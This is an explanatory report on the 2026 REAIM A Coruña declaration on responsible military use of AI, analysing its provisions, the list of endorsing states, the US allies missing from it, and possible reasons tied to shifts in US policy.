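# Who signed the REAIM 2026 declaration on military AI, and which US allies did not

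## The REAIM summits and what the 2026 declaration says

On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces. The United States and China did not. Waldersee (2026) reported these figures from the summit for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Other governments joined later, and the running list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members that border Russia, are still not on it.

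### The summit series

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of two-day conferences at which governments discuss military AI with companies, academics and civil society groups. They cover more than weapons that fire by themselves. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, gives two current examples: the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026, and decision-support systems, which recommend courses of action to commanders. Armed forces also use AI for logistics, training and intelligence analysis.

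The Netherlands and South Korea started the series. The first summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The motion called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. What the government organised was broader in subject and much softer in form. Diplomats in Geneva had already been discussing autonomous weapons for years, and the two founders wanted a conversation about everything else that armed forces do with AI, as RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) explains. (RSIS is a school of international studies in Singapore.)

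| Summit | Host | Outcome document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Call to Action (25 points) |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | South Korea | Blueprint for Action (20 points) |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Spain, with the Netherlands and South Korea | Pathways to Action (28 paragraphs) |

The Spanish summit took place later than planned. The organisers had scheduled it for September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

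The summits consist mostly of discussions, both large and small. The Seoul summit had 47 breakout sessions, an exhibition by Korean companies and a ministerial roundtable with representatives of more than 90 states, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Spain registered more than 1,500 participants. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported "more than 80 delegations" in *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), but that count includes international organisations as well as countries, which makes the figure of 85 in the Reuters report a little less certain.

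A second track runs through the United Nations, where the Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on military AI. In Resolution 79/239, of December 2024, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on the subject and report on them. In Resolution 80/58, of December 2025, it arranged three days of informal talks on that report, held in Geneva in June 2026. Spain's official agreement to hold its summit, Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2026), describes REAIM as an incubator of ideas that could prepare the ground for later negotiations in the General Assembly.

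### What it means to endorse

A government can endorse a REAIM document without parliamentary ratification. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published before the A Coruña summit, the plan was for ministers to settle the text on the second day and for the hosts to announce the endorsing states at the closing session. Governments that need more time can add their names afterwards. News reports often say "sign" instead of "endorse", and the two words are interchangeable here.

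An endorsement is therefore a political statement of support that creates no legal duty. In the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the listed countries only "underline the need" to put responsible AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help. The 2026 document asks for more specific things but has the same status. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) treats endorsements as a barometer of how far states support limits on military AI, which seems a fair reading of a name on the list. An absent name is harder to interpret, since a government may have attended and declined, stayed at home, or not answered yet.

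In this report, a US ally is a member of NATO or a state with a mutual defence treaty with the United States, such as Japan or the Philippines. Ukraine and Switzerland endorsed the declaration but are not allies by this definition. A missing ally is a US ally absent from Spain's list of endorsing countries, whatever the reason.

### The declaration, paragraph by paragraph

The document's title is REAIM Pathways to Action, and Spain also calls it the A Coruña Declaration. It has seven opening paragraphs and 21 recommendations, numbered 8 to 28.

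The declaration's opening is mostly background. Paragraph 1 lists the possible benefits of military AI (keeping soldiers out of danger, protecting civilians better, and giving commanders better information sooner) and then its risks, including bias, miscalculation, loss of control and escalation. Three other paragraphs describe REAIM's purpose. Two more "take note" of the UN's work and of a September 2025 report by the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the 2023 summit set up. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a report means acknowledging it without adopting its recommendations, and the declaration leaves out some of the Commission's proposals.

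In paragraph 7, the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders", meaning themselves along with industry, academia, civil society and international organisations, to take the actions that follow. "Invite" is about the weakest verb they could have used, and it applies to every later paragraph, including those that begin with firm words such as "ensure" or "conduct".

**Law and general practice (8–12).** The first recommendation is to comply with applicable international law, which states must do anyway. Under paragraph 10, states and individuals, not machines or algorithms, are responsible for decisions made with AI. So if a program recommends a strike that kills civilians, the commander cannot blame the program. The paragraph also warns against "accountability gaps", which arise when the programmer, the analyst and the commander can each plausibly blame one of the others for the mistake.

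Under paragraph 12, decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. The paragraph doesn't specify how much human involvement this requires, which depends on the operation, the function, the technology, the operators' training and fatigue, and the balance of risks and benefits. A state could satisfy this wording by having an officer study each target for an hour or, in other circumstances, approve a batch in minutes. The declaration never uses the phrase "human control". Spain's foreign ministry used stronger language in its closing statement, which stressed preserving human responsibility and control "at all times", especially over the use of force.

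Paragraph 11 concerns assurance, the work of showing that a system is reliable and secure. It warns that fast advances in capability, up to artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence, may outpace assurance methods.

Paragraphs 13–21, on national measures, are the longest and most practical group. They cover training for operators and commanders, risk assessment, testing and legal review. Paragraph 17 is about protecting data, including from "poisoning", in which an adversary plants false data so that a system learns the wrong thing.

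The provisions on record-keeping and command work together. Under paragraph 18, an armed force would keep audit trails that document a system throughout its life, with a mechanism for reporting incidents. A useful trail for a targeting system would show which software version was running, what data it used, what it recommended and what the operator then did. Paragraph 20 encourages clear chains of command, so that a person is responsible for each operation and each stage of a system's life. It also suggests digital forensics and after-action reviews. An investigator who knew which officer was responsible would still need the records to establish what that officer had seen on the screen, and if there were no clear chain of command, good records might show an error for which nobody was responsible.

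**International measures (22–24).** These paragraphs mainly cover voluntary confidence-building measures, an arms-control term for steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The declaration's examples are sharing information on national policies and legal review methods, joint seminars and table-top exercises, visits to facilities, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Paragraph 24 adds help for developing countries.

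**Industry, academia and civil society (25–28).** States should support joint research, tell their defence companies about the REAIM principles, and invite them to help design user interfaces. A project of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which has advised successive REAIM hosts, is one example of where this could lead. In October 2026 its head announced work on practical, voluntary guidelines for responsible industry behaviour, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

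Waldersee wrote that the signatories committed to "20 principles", but the declaration has 21 recommendations and does not use 20 as a count of anything. "Committed" is also a strong word, since the recommendations are invitations. The figure of 20 may leave out paragraph 28, which is addressed mainly to future REAIM hosts, or it may have carried over from the Seoul Blueprint, which had 20 numbered points.

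### The qualifying phrases

Much of the declaration's flexibility sits in short phrases that are easy to skip.

| Phrase | Paragraph | What it leaves to each state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "as applicable" | 7 | Which recommendations concern it |
| "where appropriate" | 15 | Whether a system needs formal qualification or certification |
| "consistent with applicable international legal obligations" | 16 | What its treaties and its own procedures require of a weapons review |
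| "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" | 23 | Whether to take part in confidence-building at all |
| "where consistent with national security" | 23(a) | What information to keep secret |
| "where feasible and consistent with national security" | 23(c) | Whether to let foreign visitors into a facility |

The declaration has to refer to "applicable" law to be accurate, because the dozens of states it is written for have ratified different treaties. The national security phrases give states more leeway, because each state judges for itself what its security requires and no outside body reviews that judgement. The declaration has no reporting deadline or inspection mechanism.

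The German news site heise, in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported from the summit that risk assessments are necessary before a system goes into operation. Paragraph 14 is softer, inviting states to "consider" such assessments.

### What paragraphs 14 to 16 would involve in practice

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy targeting software that combines satellite images, intercepted communications and a database of known military sites into a ranked list of buildings to strike. An officer approves or rejects each one.

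*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a US strike on a school during the Iran war. According to the accounts it cites, an AI algorithm identified the target, the underlying data was out of date, and human oversight failed to catch the error. These are allegations, and the United States has not endorsed the declaration. But the case suggests a kind of failure that the ministry should worry about and could look for in advance.

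Paragraph 14 comes first, and calls for an assessment of legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment. The assessors would ask how old the database entries are and what happens when a barracks becomes a school. They would also ask whether the officer can see which record led to a recommendation (the paragraph mentions explainability) and has time to check it. They would repeat the assessment when the supplier updates the software or the army moves it to a new theatre, since the paragraph also calls for regular updates.

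Under paragraph 15, the ministry would then set requirements in proportion to the risks, test the tool against them, and approve it only for a defined use. A tool that finds tanks in open country may not be able to classify buildings in a city. The trial should include many sites that have changed use, and real officers working under time pressure, because the ministry intends to field the software and the officer together.

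Such a trial has to be fairly large. If the ministry wants 95 per cent confidence that the tool wrongly recommends fewer than 1 in 100 protected buildings, it must test about 300 representative protected buildings without a single wrong recommendation. At a true error rate of exactly 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at about 300 cases. The declaration sets no such threshold, so one ministry could demand 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 cases without an error, while another could accept a demonstration by the manufacturer as proportionate.

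The last step is the legal review in paragraph 16, in which lawyers examine whether international law would prohibit the new weapon or way of fighting in some or all circumstances. States that belong to the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already have this duty for new weapons. For the targeting aid, the lawyers would ask whether officers using it can still distinguish civilian from military objects and take feasible precautions before an attack. They might approve it on conditions, such as requiring a recent image and a second source before a building goes on the list.

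Paragraph 16 applies to "weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI", and a program that only recommends targets does not obviously fall under any of those terms. A ministry could classify such a program as office software, skip the review, and reasonably argue that it had followed the text, though a more cautious ministry would review it anyway.

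## Which states signed and which US allies are missing

Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes the official list of endorsing states on a web page; the declaration itself does not name them. The page begins "As of today" and lists the states alphabetically, without dates. Thirty-five states had endorsed the declaration when the summit closed. The total had reached 40 when RSIS counted three weeks later, on 26 February, and the current 45 by 18 November.

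It is not clear which ten states joined late. Spain's page doesn't include an earlier version of the list, and press reports from the day give only the total and a few examples. RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*, which draws on the Reuters report, names seven of the original 35: Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Spain, as host, was presumably an eighth. Albania may have been a ninth, since its Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs wrote that the summit had adopted a declaration and that all participating countries had joined it. Not all of them had, but the ministry would be unlikely to write this if Albania had not joined.

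These are the 45 states, grouped by alliance and region:

| Group | States on Spain's list |
| --- | --- |
| NATO and EU (18) | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
| NATO, not EU (6) | Albania, Canada, Iceland, Norway, Turkey, United Kingdom |
| EU, not NATO (4) | Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta |
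| Other Europe and the Caucasus (4) | Armenia, Georgia, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Asia and the Pacific (6) | Australia, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Africa (4) | Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal |
| Latin America (3) | Chile, Ecuador, Panama |

### The gaps in NATO and the EU

Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members signed. The eight that did not are the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. In the EU, 22 of 27 members signed, including all four that are outside NATO. The other five are the Baltic states, Poland and Slovakia.

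The missing European allies are all in the eastern half of the alliance, but other eastern allies signed. Of the six European NATO members that have a land border with Russia, Finland and Norway signed, while Poland and the three Baltic states did not, so bordering Russia does not by itself explain the absences. Of the four members that border Ukraine, Hungary and Romania signed, while Poland and Slovakia did not. In the western Balkans, Albania and Croatia signed, but neighbouring Montenegro did not.

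At least one of the seven, North Macedonia, sent a minister to the summit in A Coruña but was still not on the list nine months later. *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, reports that defence minister Margarita Robles met counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, North Macedonia and Mauritania during the summit. Of those five countries, only Kenya is on the list. North Macedonia's absence from the list can't be explained by a failure to attend, but it doesn't prove a refusal either, since the government may have meant to sign and never finished the paperwork.

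The evidence is weaker for the other six. Neither the magazine nor the foreign ministry's closing statement mentions a delegation from Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro or the Baltic states. Both accounts are short and leave out most delegations, so the omission is little evidence that these states were absent.

### Asia and the Pacific

Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, which all have mutual defence treaties with the United States, signed the declaration. Thailand did not sign it. Thailand counts as a US ally because both countries belong to the 1954 Manila Pact, a collective defence treaty for Southeast Asia that is still in force.

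New Zealand is also absent, but it is a borderline case as a US ally. It is a party to the 1951 ANZUS treaty with Australia and the United States, but the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986 after a dispute over visits by nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Including Thailand, eight US allies are missing, or nine if New Zealand still counts as an ally.

(A very literal reader would go further. The 1947 Rio Treaty commits the United States and much of Latin America to each other's defence, which would make allies of Chile and Panama, who signed, and of Argentina and Brazil, who did not. Few people have the Rio Treaty in mind when they talk about US allies, and the counts here leave it out.)

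Unlike Poland, Thailand was also missing from the 2023 list. RSIS noted in January 2025 that Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines were the only members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to have endorsed the 2024 Blueprint. Thailand is also a member, so it had not endorsed the Blueprint by then. Its absence from the 2026 A Coruña declaration therefore probably needs no explanation specific to that year.

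The ASEAN record also shows how much these lists change for no visible reason. Malaysia endorsed the 2023 text but, by that January count, not the 2024 Blueprint. Brunei endorsed the Blueprint but not the 2026 declaration, while the Philippines endorsed both. Singapore is the only ASEAN member that has signed all three documents. RSIS had hoped that more of the region would follow Singapore's lead, but the ASEAN total fell from three in 2024 to two in 2026.

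### How many states attended

Waldersee reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending agreed to the declaration. That is 41 per cent, so "two in five" would have been more accurate than the report's "around a third".

The attendance figure of 85 is also less certain than the figure of 35 signatories, since the Spanish foreign ministry's count of delegations includes international organisations. Revista Española de Defensa gives "some 85 delegations", and the Reuters figure may come from the same count. If ten of the 85 were organisations such as UN bodies, then 75 states attended and 47 per cent of them signed on the day.

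Other accounts give lower numbers. heise reported that 80 states were represented and that the recommendations fell short of a majority. The Albanian ministry put attendance at over 60 states.

| Attendance figure | Given by | Share with 35 endorsements | Share with 45, if all latecomers attended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 countries | Waldersee | 41% | 53% |
| 80 states | heise | 44% | 56% |
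| Over 60 states | Albanian Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs | up to 57% | up to 74% |

The Albanian figure is the least reliable, because the statement it comes from also wrongly described every participant as joining the declaration. It still matters in principle, because the 35 signatories were a majority of the states present if fewer than 70 attended. A count of 85 delegations that includes organisations does not completely rule that out.

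An attendance list would settle the question, but the two Spanish ministries give only totals, and it is not entirely clear whether these count delegations that registered or delegations that came. The difference was large for individuals. The foreign ministry's figure of more than 1,500 people is for registrations, while heise reported 1,200 participants and Revista Española de Defensa just over 1,000. Bad weather disrupted travel to A Coruña that week. Robles missed the opening ceremony, and the Spanish foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, never arrived, so a director general closed the summit. Some foreign delegations may have had similar trouble.

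The last column of the table needs care because the ten states that signed late may not all have been in A Coruña. If all ten were there, the headline figure rises from 35 of 85 attending states (41 per cent) to 45 of 85 (53 per cent), a majority. If none were, it stays at 41 per cent. The true share lies somewhere in that range, assuming the count of 85 is correct.

### Compared with The Hague and Seoul

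| Summit | States attending | Endorsements | Share of attendees | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 80 | 57 | Up to 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 91 to 96 | 61 | 64–67% | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | About 85 | 35 at the close, 45 later | 41% at the close | No | No |

The 2023 attendance figure comes from Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*, which also reported 60 endorsements. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), spoke of more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. But the official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gave the same number a month later. Hoekstra may have counted promises that did not turn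 into signatures.

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced 61 endorsements two days after the 2024 summit, and that number is firm. Attendance is a little less certain. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives 96 countries, of which 61 signed and 30 did not. Those two numbers add up to 91, which would fit the ministry's "over 90" as well as 96 does. With either total, about two thirds of the states present signed in Seoul, compared with two fifths in A Coruña.

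Between Seoul and A Coruña, support fell from 61 governments to 35 when comparing closing-day totals, a drop of 43 per cent, and from 61 to 45 when comparing the latest totals, a drop of 26 per cent. The earlier summits seem to have had nearly all their signatures at once. The Dutch list of 57 dates from the day the first summit closed. Seoul had 61 within days, and *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), a letter to the Dutch parliament from the Dutch Ministries of Defence and Foreign Affairs, reported the same total fifteen months later. The latest totals are a fairer measure of how many governments support the text, but the closing-day totals are better evidence that something about A Coruña made governments slower to commit.

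The share of attendees that signed can also mislead, because a host that invites many doubtful states will get a lower percentage. The three totals are roughly 30, 32 and 23 per cent of the UN's 193 members. That is still a fall, but a smaller one than the fall in the share of attendees.

### Whether China endorsed the 2023 text

It did. China is on the Dutch government's official list, between Chile and Croatia.

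The confusion comes from the Reuters report on A Coruña, in which Waldersee wrote that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the two earlier summits. That sentence merges two documents, the 2023 Call to Action and the 2024 blueprint, and RBC-Ukraine later repeated it. Reuters' earlier reports were correct. In February 2023, its *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China and the United States had both signed the Call to Action. In September 2024, Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that China had supported the Call to Action but not the blueprint.

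China stopped endorsing REAIM's outcome documents in 2024, and the United States did so in 2026. As RSIS points out, the A Coruña declaration is the first of these documents that neither country has endorsed. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia signed in 2023, but only France and the United Kingdom signed in 2026.

Some other military powers have not signed at any of the summits. India and Israel attended the Seoul summit without signing, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, and neither is on the 2023 or the 2026 list. The organisers excluded Russia from Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine.

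### Who left and who joined since 2023

Because the 2023 and 2026 lists both give names, it is possible to compare them state by state. They have 33 states in common.

| Change from 2023 to 2026 | States |
| --- | --- |
| Off the list: NATO members (8) | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia, United States |
| Off the list: others (16) | Azerbaijan, China, El Salvador, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Palestine, Qatar, Rwanda, Serbia, Tunisia, Yemen, Zimbabwe |
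| New on the list (12) | Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, Philippines, Senegal, Ukraine |

All eight NATO members that did not sign in 2026 had endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. So at least then, Poland, Slovakia, the Baltic states and the two Balkan allies did not avoid REAIM documents on principle. But the Call to Action required much less, and a state could support it without having any view on audit trails or legal reviews.

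Among the 2023 endorsers, states outside NATO were about twice as likely to drop out as members. Of the 29 endorsers that are in NATO today, 8 (28 per cent) are missing from the 2026 list, compared with 16 of the other 28 (57 per cent). NATO members made up 51 per cent of the 2023 list and make up 53 per cent of the current one. The absence of Poland or Estonia attracts attention because people expect such states to sign alongside Germany and the Netherlands, while few observers expected that of Yemen or Zimbabwe.

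Support fell most in the Arab world, from eight endorsers in 2023 (Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia and Yemen) to only Morocco in 2026. Several delegates told Waldersee that strained transatlantic relations made some countries hesitate. That might explain why some European countries are missing, but it is harder to see why it would have influenced Tunisia. If the explanation applies only to NATO members, it accounts for at most a third of the departures.

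Three NATO members that had not endorsed in 2023, Albania, Hungary and Iceland, endorsed the 2026 declaration. Eight other members dropped out, so the alliance's total fell by five, from 29 to 24. New endorsements from Austria, Hungary and Ireland likewise offset some of the EU's losses, and its total fell from 24 to 22.

Two of the new signatories, Pakistan and Kenya, had been involved in the preparations. Spain held regional consultations in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi during 2025, according to the letter from the Dutch ministries. Kenya had also co-hosted the Seoul summit with the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and all of the Seoul hosts signed the 2026 declaration. Taking part may make governments more willing to sign, or governments that are already keen may be more likely to volunteer as hosts.

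A similar comparison with 2024 would be more useful, because the Blueprint is closer to the A Coruña text in both date and content. However, South Korea's announcement gives only the total of 61 supporters, not their names. Even if all 45 current signatories endorsed the Blueprint, at least 16 of its supporters are missing now. They include Brunei and the United States, the only NATO member among them that these accounts identify. The lack of names matters for the seven European allies, because their 2023 signatures do not show when they stopped signing. If Poland had already not endorsed the Blueprint in September 2024, its absence from the 2026 list could hardly have begun as a reaction to the transatlantic disputes of early 2026.

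## The case that uncertainty about Washington kept allies from signing

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from several attendees and delegates in A Coruña. They told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about transatlantic ties in the coming months and years, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Reuters report does not name these people or any of the hesitant countries.

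The wording is ambiguous. An "attendee" could be a diplomat with instructions from a capital or a professor who had talked to diplomats. "Joint agreements" could mean this declaration or agreements in general. And a government that hesitated on 5 February may have signed in March, which would make it one of the 45 signatories.

Still, the account deserves some weight. Several people gave it while governments were deciding, and a diplomat whose country depends on US protection would hardly criticise Washington on the record. Official statements don't help much either, because a month after the summit no state had officially explained why it did or didn't endorse the declaration, according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026).

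### The change in US policy

Under President Biden, governments that signed a REAIM document were doing something Washington visibly wanted. The United States endorsed both earlier REAIM documents and, at the Hague summit, launched its own non-binding Political Declaration, with ten measures for armed forces that use AI. Thirty-two states had endorsed the Political Declaration by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. By March 2024 there were 54, and the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries to plan further work, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

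That ended in 2025. In February, a US delegation led by Vice President JD Vance refused to sign the final declaration of the Paris AI summit, which Worldcrunch described as the first international document drafted since Donald Trump's return to office. Just Security reported shortly before the A Coruña summit that work on the Political Declaration had stopped the same year.

On 6 November 2025, the United States voted in a General Assembly committee against the text that became Resolution 80/58, although it had supported the previous year's version. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee approved the new text by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The United States was the only NATO member to vote no, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

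In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States promised to reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI. It warned that the resolution could lead to "centralized control" over the technology and over American soldiers, though the resolution's main practical effect was three days of informal talks. It added that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

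But the delegation also wrote that it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", which is where REAIM takes place. An ally reading this in November could reasonably have concluded that Washington had no objection to the Spanish summit. Ten days before the vote, however, the delegation had said in a speech, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), that efforts to control AI through "the UN or other global bodies" were counterproductive. It was unclear whether "other global bodies" included REAIM, a summit series with no powers over anyone.

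The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January, less than four weeks before the summit. It is a six-page memorandum about becoming an "AI-first" force. Officials are to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is roughly how well a system does what its users intend). "Responsible AI" appears only in the heading of a paragraph about avoiding models with ideological "tuning" and buying AI services on contracts that permit "any lawful use".

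Parts of the strategy conflict with the A Coruña declaration. The declaration recommends testing in proportion to risk, while the strategy orders officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute, which would include any rule the department adopted to follow a non-binding declaration. The department also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to repeat a risk assessment for each one.

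The memorandum mentions allies once, as a source of "access, capabilities, investments, and insights", and does not address what they should sign. According to Just Security, the administration's new National Defense Strategy dismisses the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. An ally that read the two documents together could conclude that Washington no longer valued this kind of diplomacy.

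### The missing US explanation

The US government does not seem to have given a public reason for not endorsing the declaration. Waldersee doesn't report one, and neither the two UN statements nor the AI strategy mentions REAIM.

Possible reasons are that US officials disliked the detailed recommendations on testing and record-keeping, objected to REAIM's role in preparing for UN negotiations, or didn't care much either way. There is some support for the last possibility in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a commentary by Horowitz and Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They report that the American and Chinese delegations were both substantially smaller than in Seoul, but don't give numbers.

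Opposition to the basic idea of human responsibility seems a less likely reason. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made by AI. Neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement also came nine months after the summit, so it is only weak evidence of what US officials thought in February.

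The lack of an explanation matters more to the allies than Washington's true reason for not signing. If the United States had said that it found paragraph 15 too burdensome, Poland could have judged whether that was a reason not to sign. Without a stated reason, allied governments had to guess whether Washington was hostile to the declaration or merely uninterested in it.

### Greenland and the timing

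In January 2026 Trump renewed his demand for US control of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. On 17 January he threatened tariffs on eight European allies that opposed him, but withdrew the threat on 21 January. The summit opened two weeks later. RSIS describes how relations between the United States and Europe had shifted before the summit, mentioning concern about annexation as well as older disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

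Spain had planned to hold the summit in September 2025, before the US vote against the UN resolution, the new AI strategy and the Greenland crisis. It was postponed to February 2026, after all three. By then, a government that would have signed in September without much thought had good reason to think twice.

This is still only a coincidence of timing, and support for REAIM could have been falling for other reasons well before September. The Greenland crisis also explains a missing signature in February better than one still missing in November.

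### How doubts about Washington could stop a signature

"Uncertainty about Washington" can mean at least three things: allies feared displeasing the US government, they were waiting for its policy to become clearer, or the American diplomats who used to gather signatures were gone. The evidence for each differs considerably.

The simplest explanation is that allies feared a quarrel with Washington. For Poland or Estonia, the US commitment to help defend them against Russia is worth far more than signing the declaration. Suppose a government values the goodwill it would earn by signing at 1, and the damage from a serious quarrel with Washington at 100. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that signing will cause such a quarrel, even if nobody in Washington has made a threat.

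This is an inference. The people who spoke to Waldersee described tension and uncertainty, which is not quite the same as fear, and the accounts of the summit include no US request that allies not sign. The inference also doesn't explain why Finland and Romania signed, since they rely on the same American commitment.

A government that expects no punishment for signing might still prefer to know the American position before settling its own. Horowitz and Kahn make roughly this argument. They write that states unsure how their relations with the United States (and, to a lesser extent, China) will develop find it difficult to commit to international cooperation, or to sign statements of principle that the great powers could oppose. Concern about that opposition may involve some fear, but they emphasize uncertainty.

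The doubt about "coming months and years" in the Reuters account closely matches the idea that allies were waiting, so this is the only mechanism that someone at the summit more or less reported. Horowitz and Kahn mostly add informed interpretation, not more firsthand evidence. Horowitz worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, but their article, published a week after the summit, does not name a hesitant government or cite an official from one.

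The Department of War's January strategy memorandum left several decisions about military AI pending. Officials had 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models, and 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into contracts. They also had to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, so it was unclear how much of the old guidance would survive. An ally that plans to buy American targeting software, or to fight alongside forces that use it, might well want to see the results before announcing how it would test such software and keep records of its use.

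Spain also kept its list open, so a government could add its name in the summer and lose only a little credit with the hosts. Removing its name later would be embarrassing and might offend the other signatories, so even a government that was fairly sure it would eventually sign had some reason to wait.

If governments were waiting for US policy to become clearer, some of them should have signed late, and ten did. This weakly supports the explanation, although slow paperwork would produce the same pattern. A bigger problem is that the remaining allies still had not signed by 18 November, four months after the later of the two deadlines. Perhaps they found US policy just as unsettled as before, or perhaps they put off the decision in February and never returned to it.

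The loss of American diplomats could have reduced the number of signatures even if no allied government considered Washington when deciding. Foreign ministries receive far more declarations than they can study, and a call from the US embassy gives them a reason to pick one out, get the defence ministry's agreement and reply before the deadline. The Political Declaration grew from 32 to 54 endorsements in under five months, which suggests that American diplomats were good at winning endorsements.

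Many of them have since lost their jobs. Layoffs in July 2025 largely eliminated two State Department technology offices, according to a former official quoted in Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025). The department fired all five civil servants in one of them, the office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology, three people told Cybersecurity Dive. Staff who had been due to move from the two offices to the department's cyber bureau included AI specialists. The department also decided to merge its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. Current and former officials expected this to reduce the government's capacity in both fields, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*.

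The cuts are well documented, but their connection to A Coruña is only inferred. There seems to be no published account of US diplomats collecting signatures for the 2023 and 2024 REAIM documents, as opposed to the United States' own Political Declaration. The Dutch, South Korean and Spanish foreign ministries also had diplomats who could ask governments to sign.

This mechanism also doesn't fit Poland and the Baltic states very well, since they have capable foreign ministries and many EU colleagues who could remind them of a deadline. It may better fit small administrations such as Montenegro's. Unlike the explanations based on fear and waiting, it could also apply outside Europe. Tunisia or Mongolia, for example, might have missed the declaration because no American diplomat asked them to sign it.

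### Denmark and Canada

Denmark and Canada are both on the list of signatories published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, though they should have been among the first to stay away if trouble with Washington kept allies from signing. Trump wanted to take Greenland from Denmark and had said repeatedly that Canada should become the 51st US state. He also threatened Denmark and seven other countries with tariffs over Greenland, and all seven are on the list: Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. None of the European allies that did not sign was a target of that threat.

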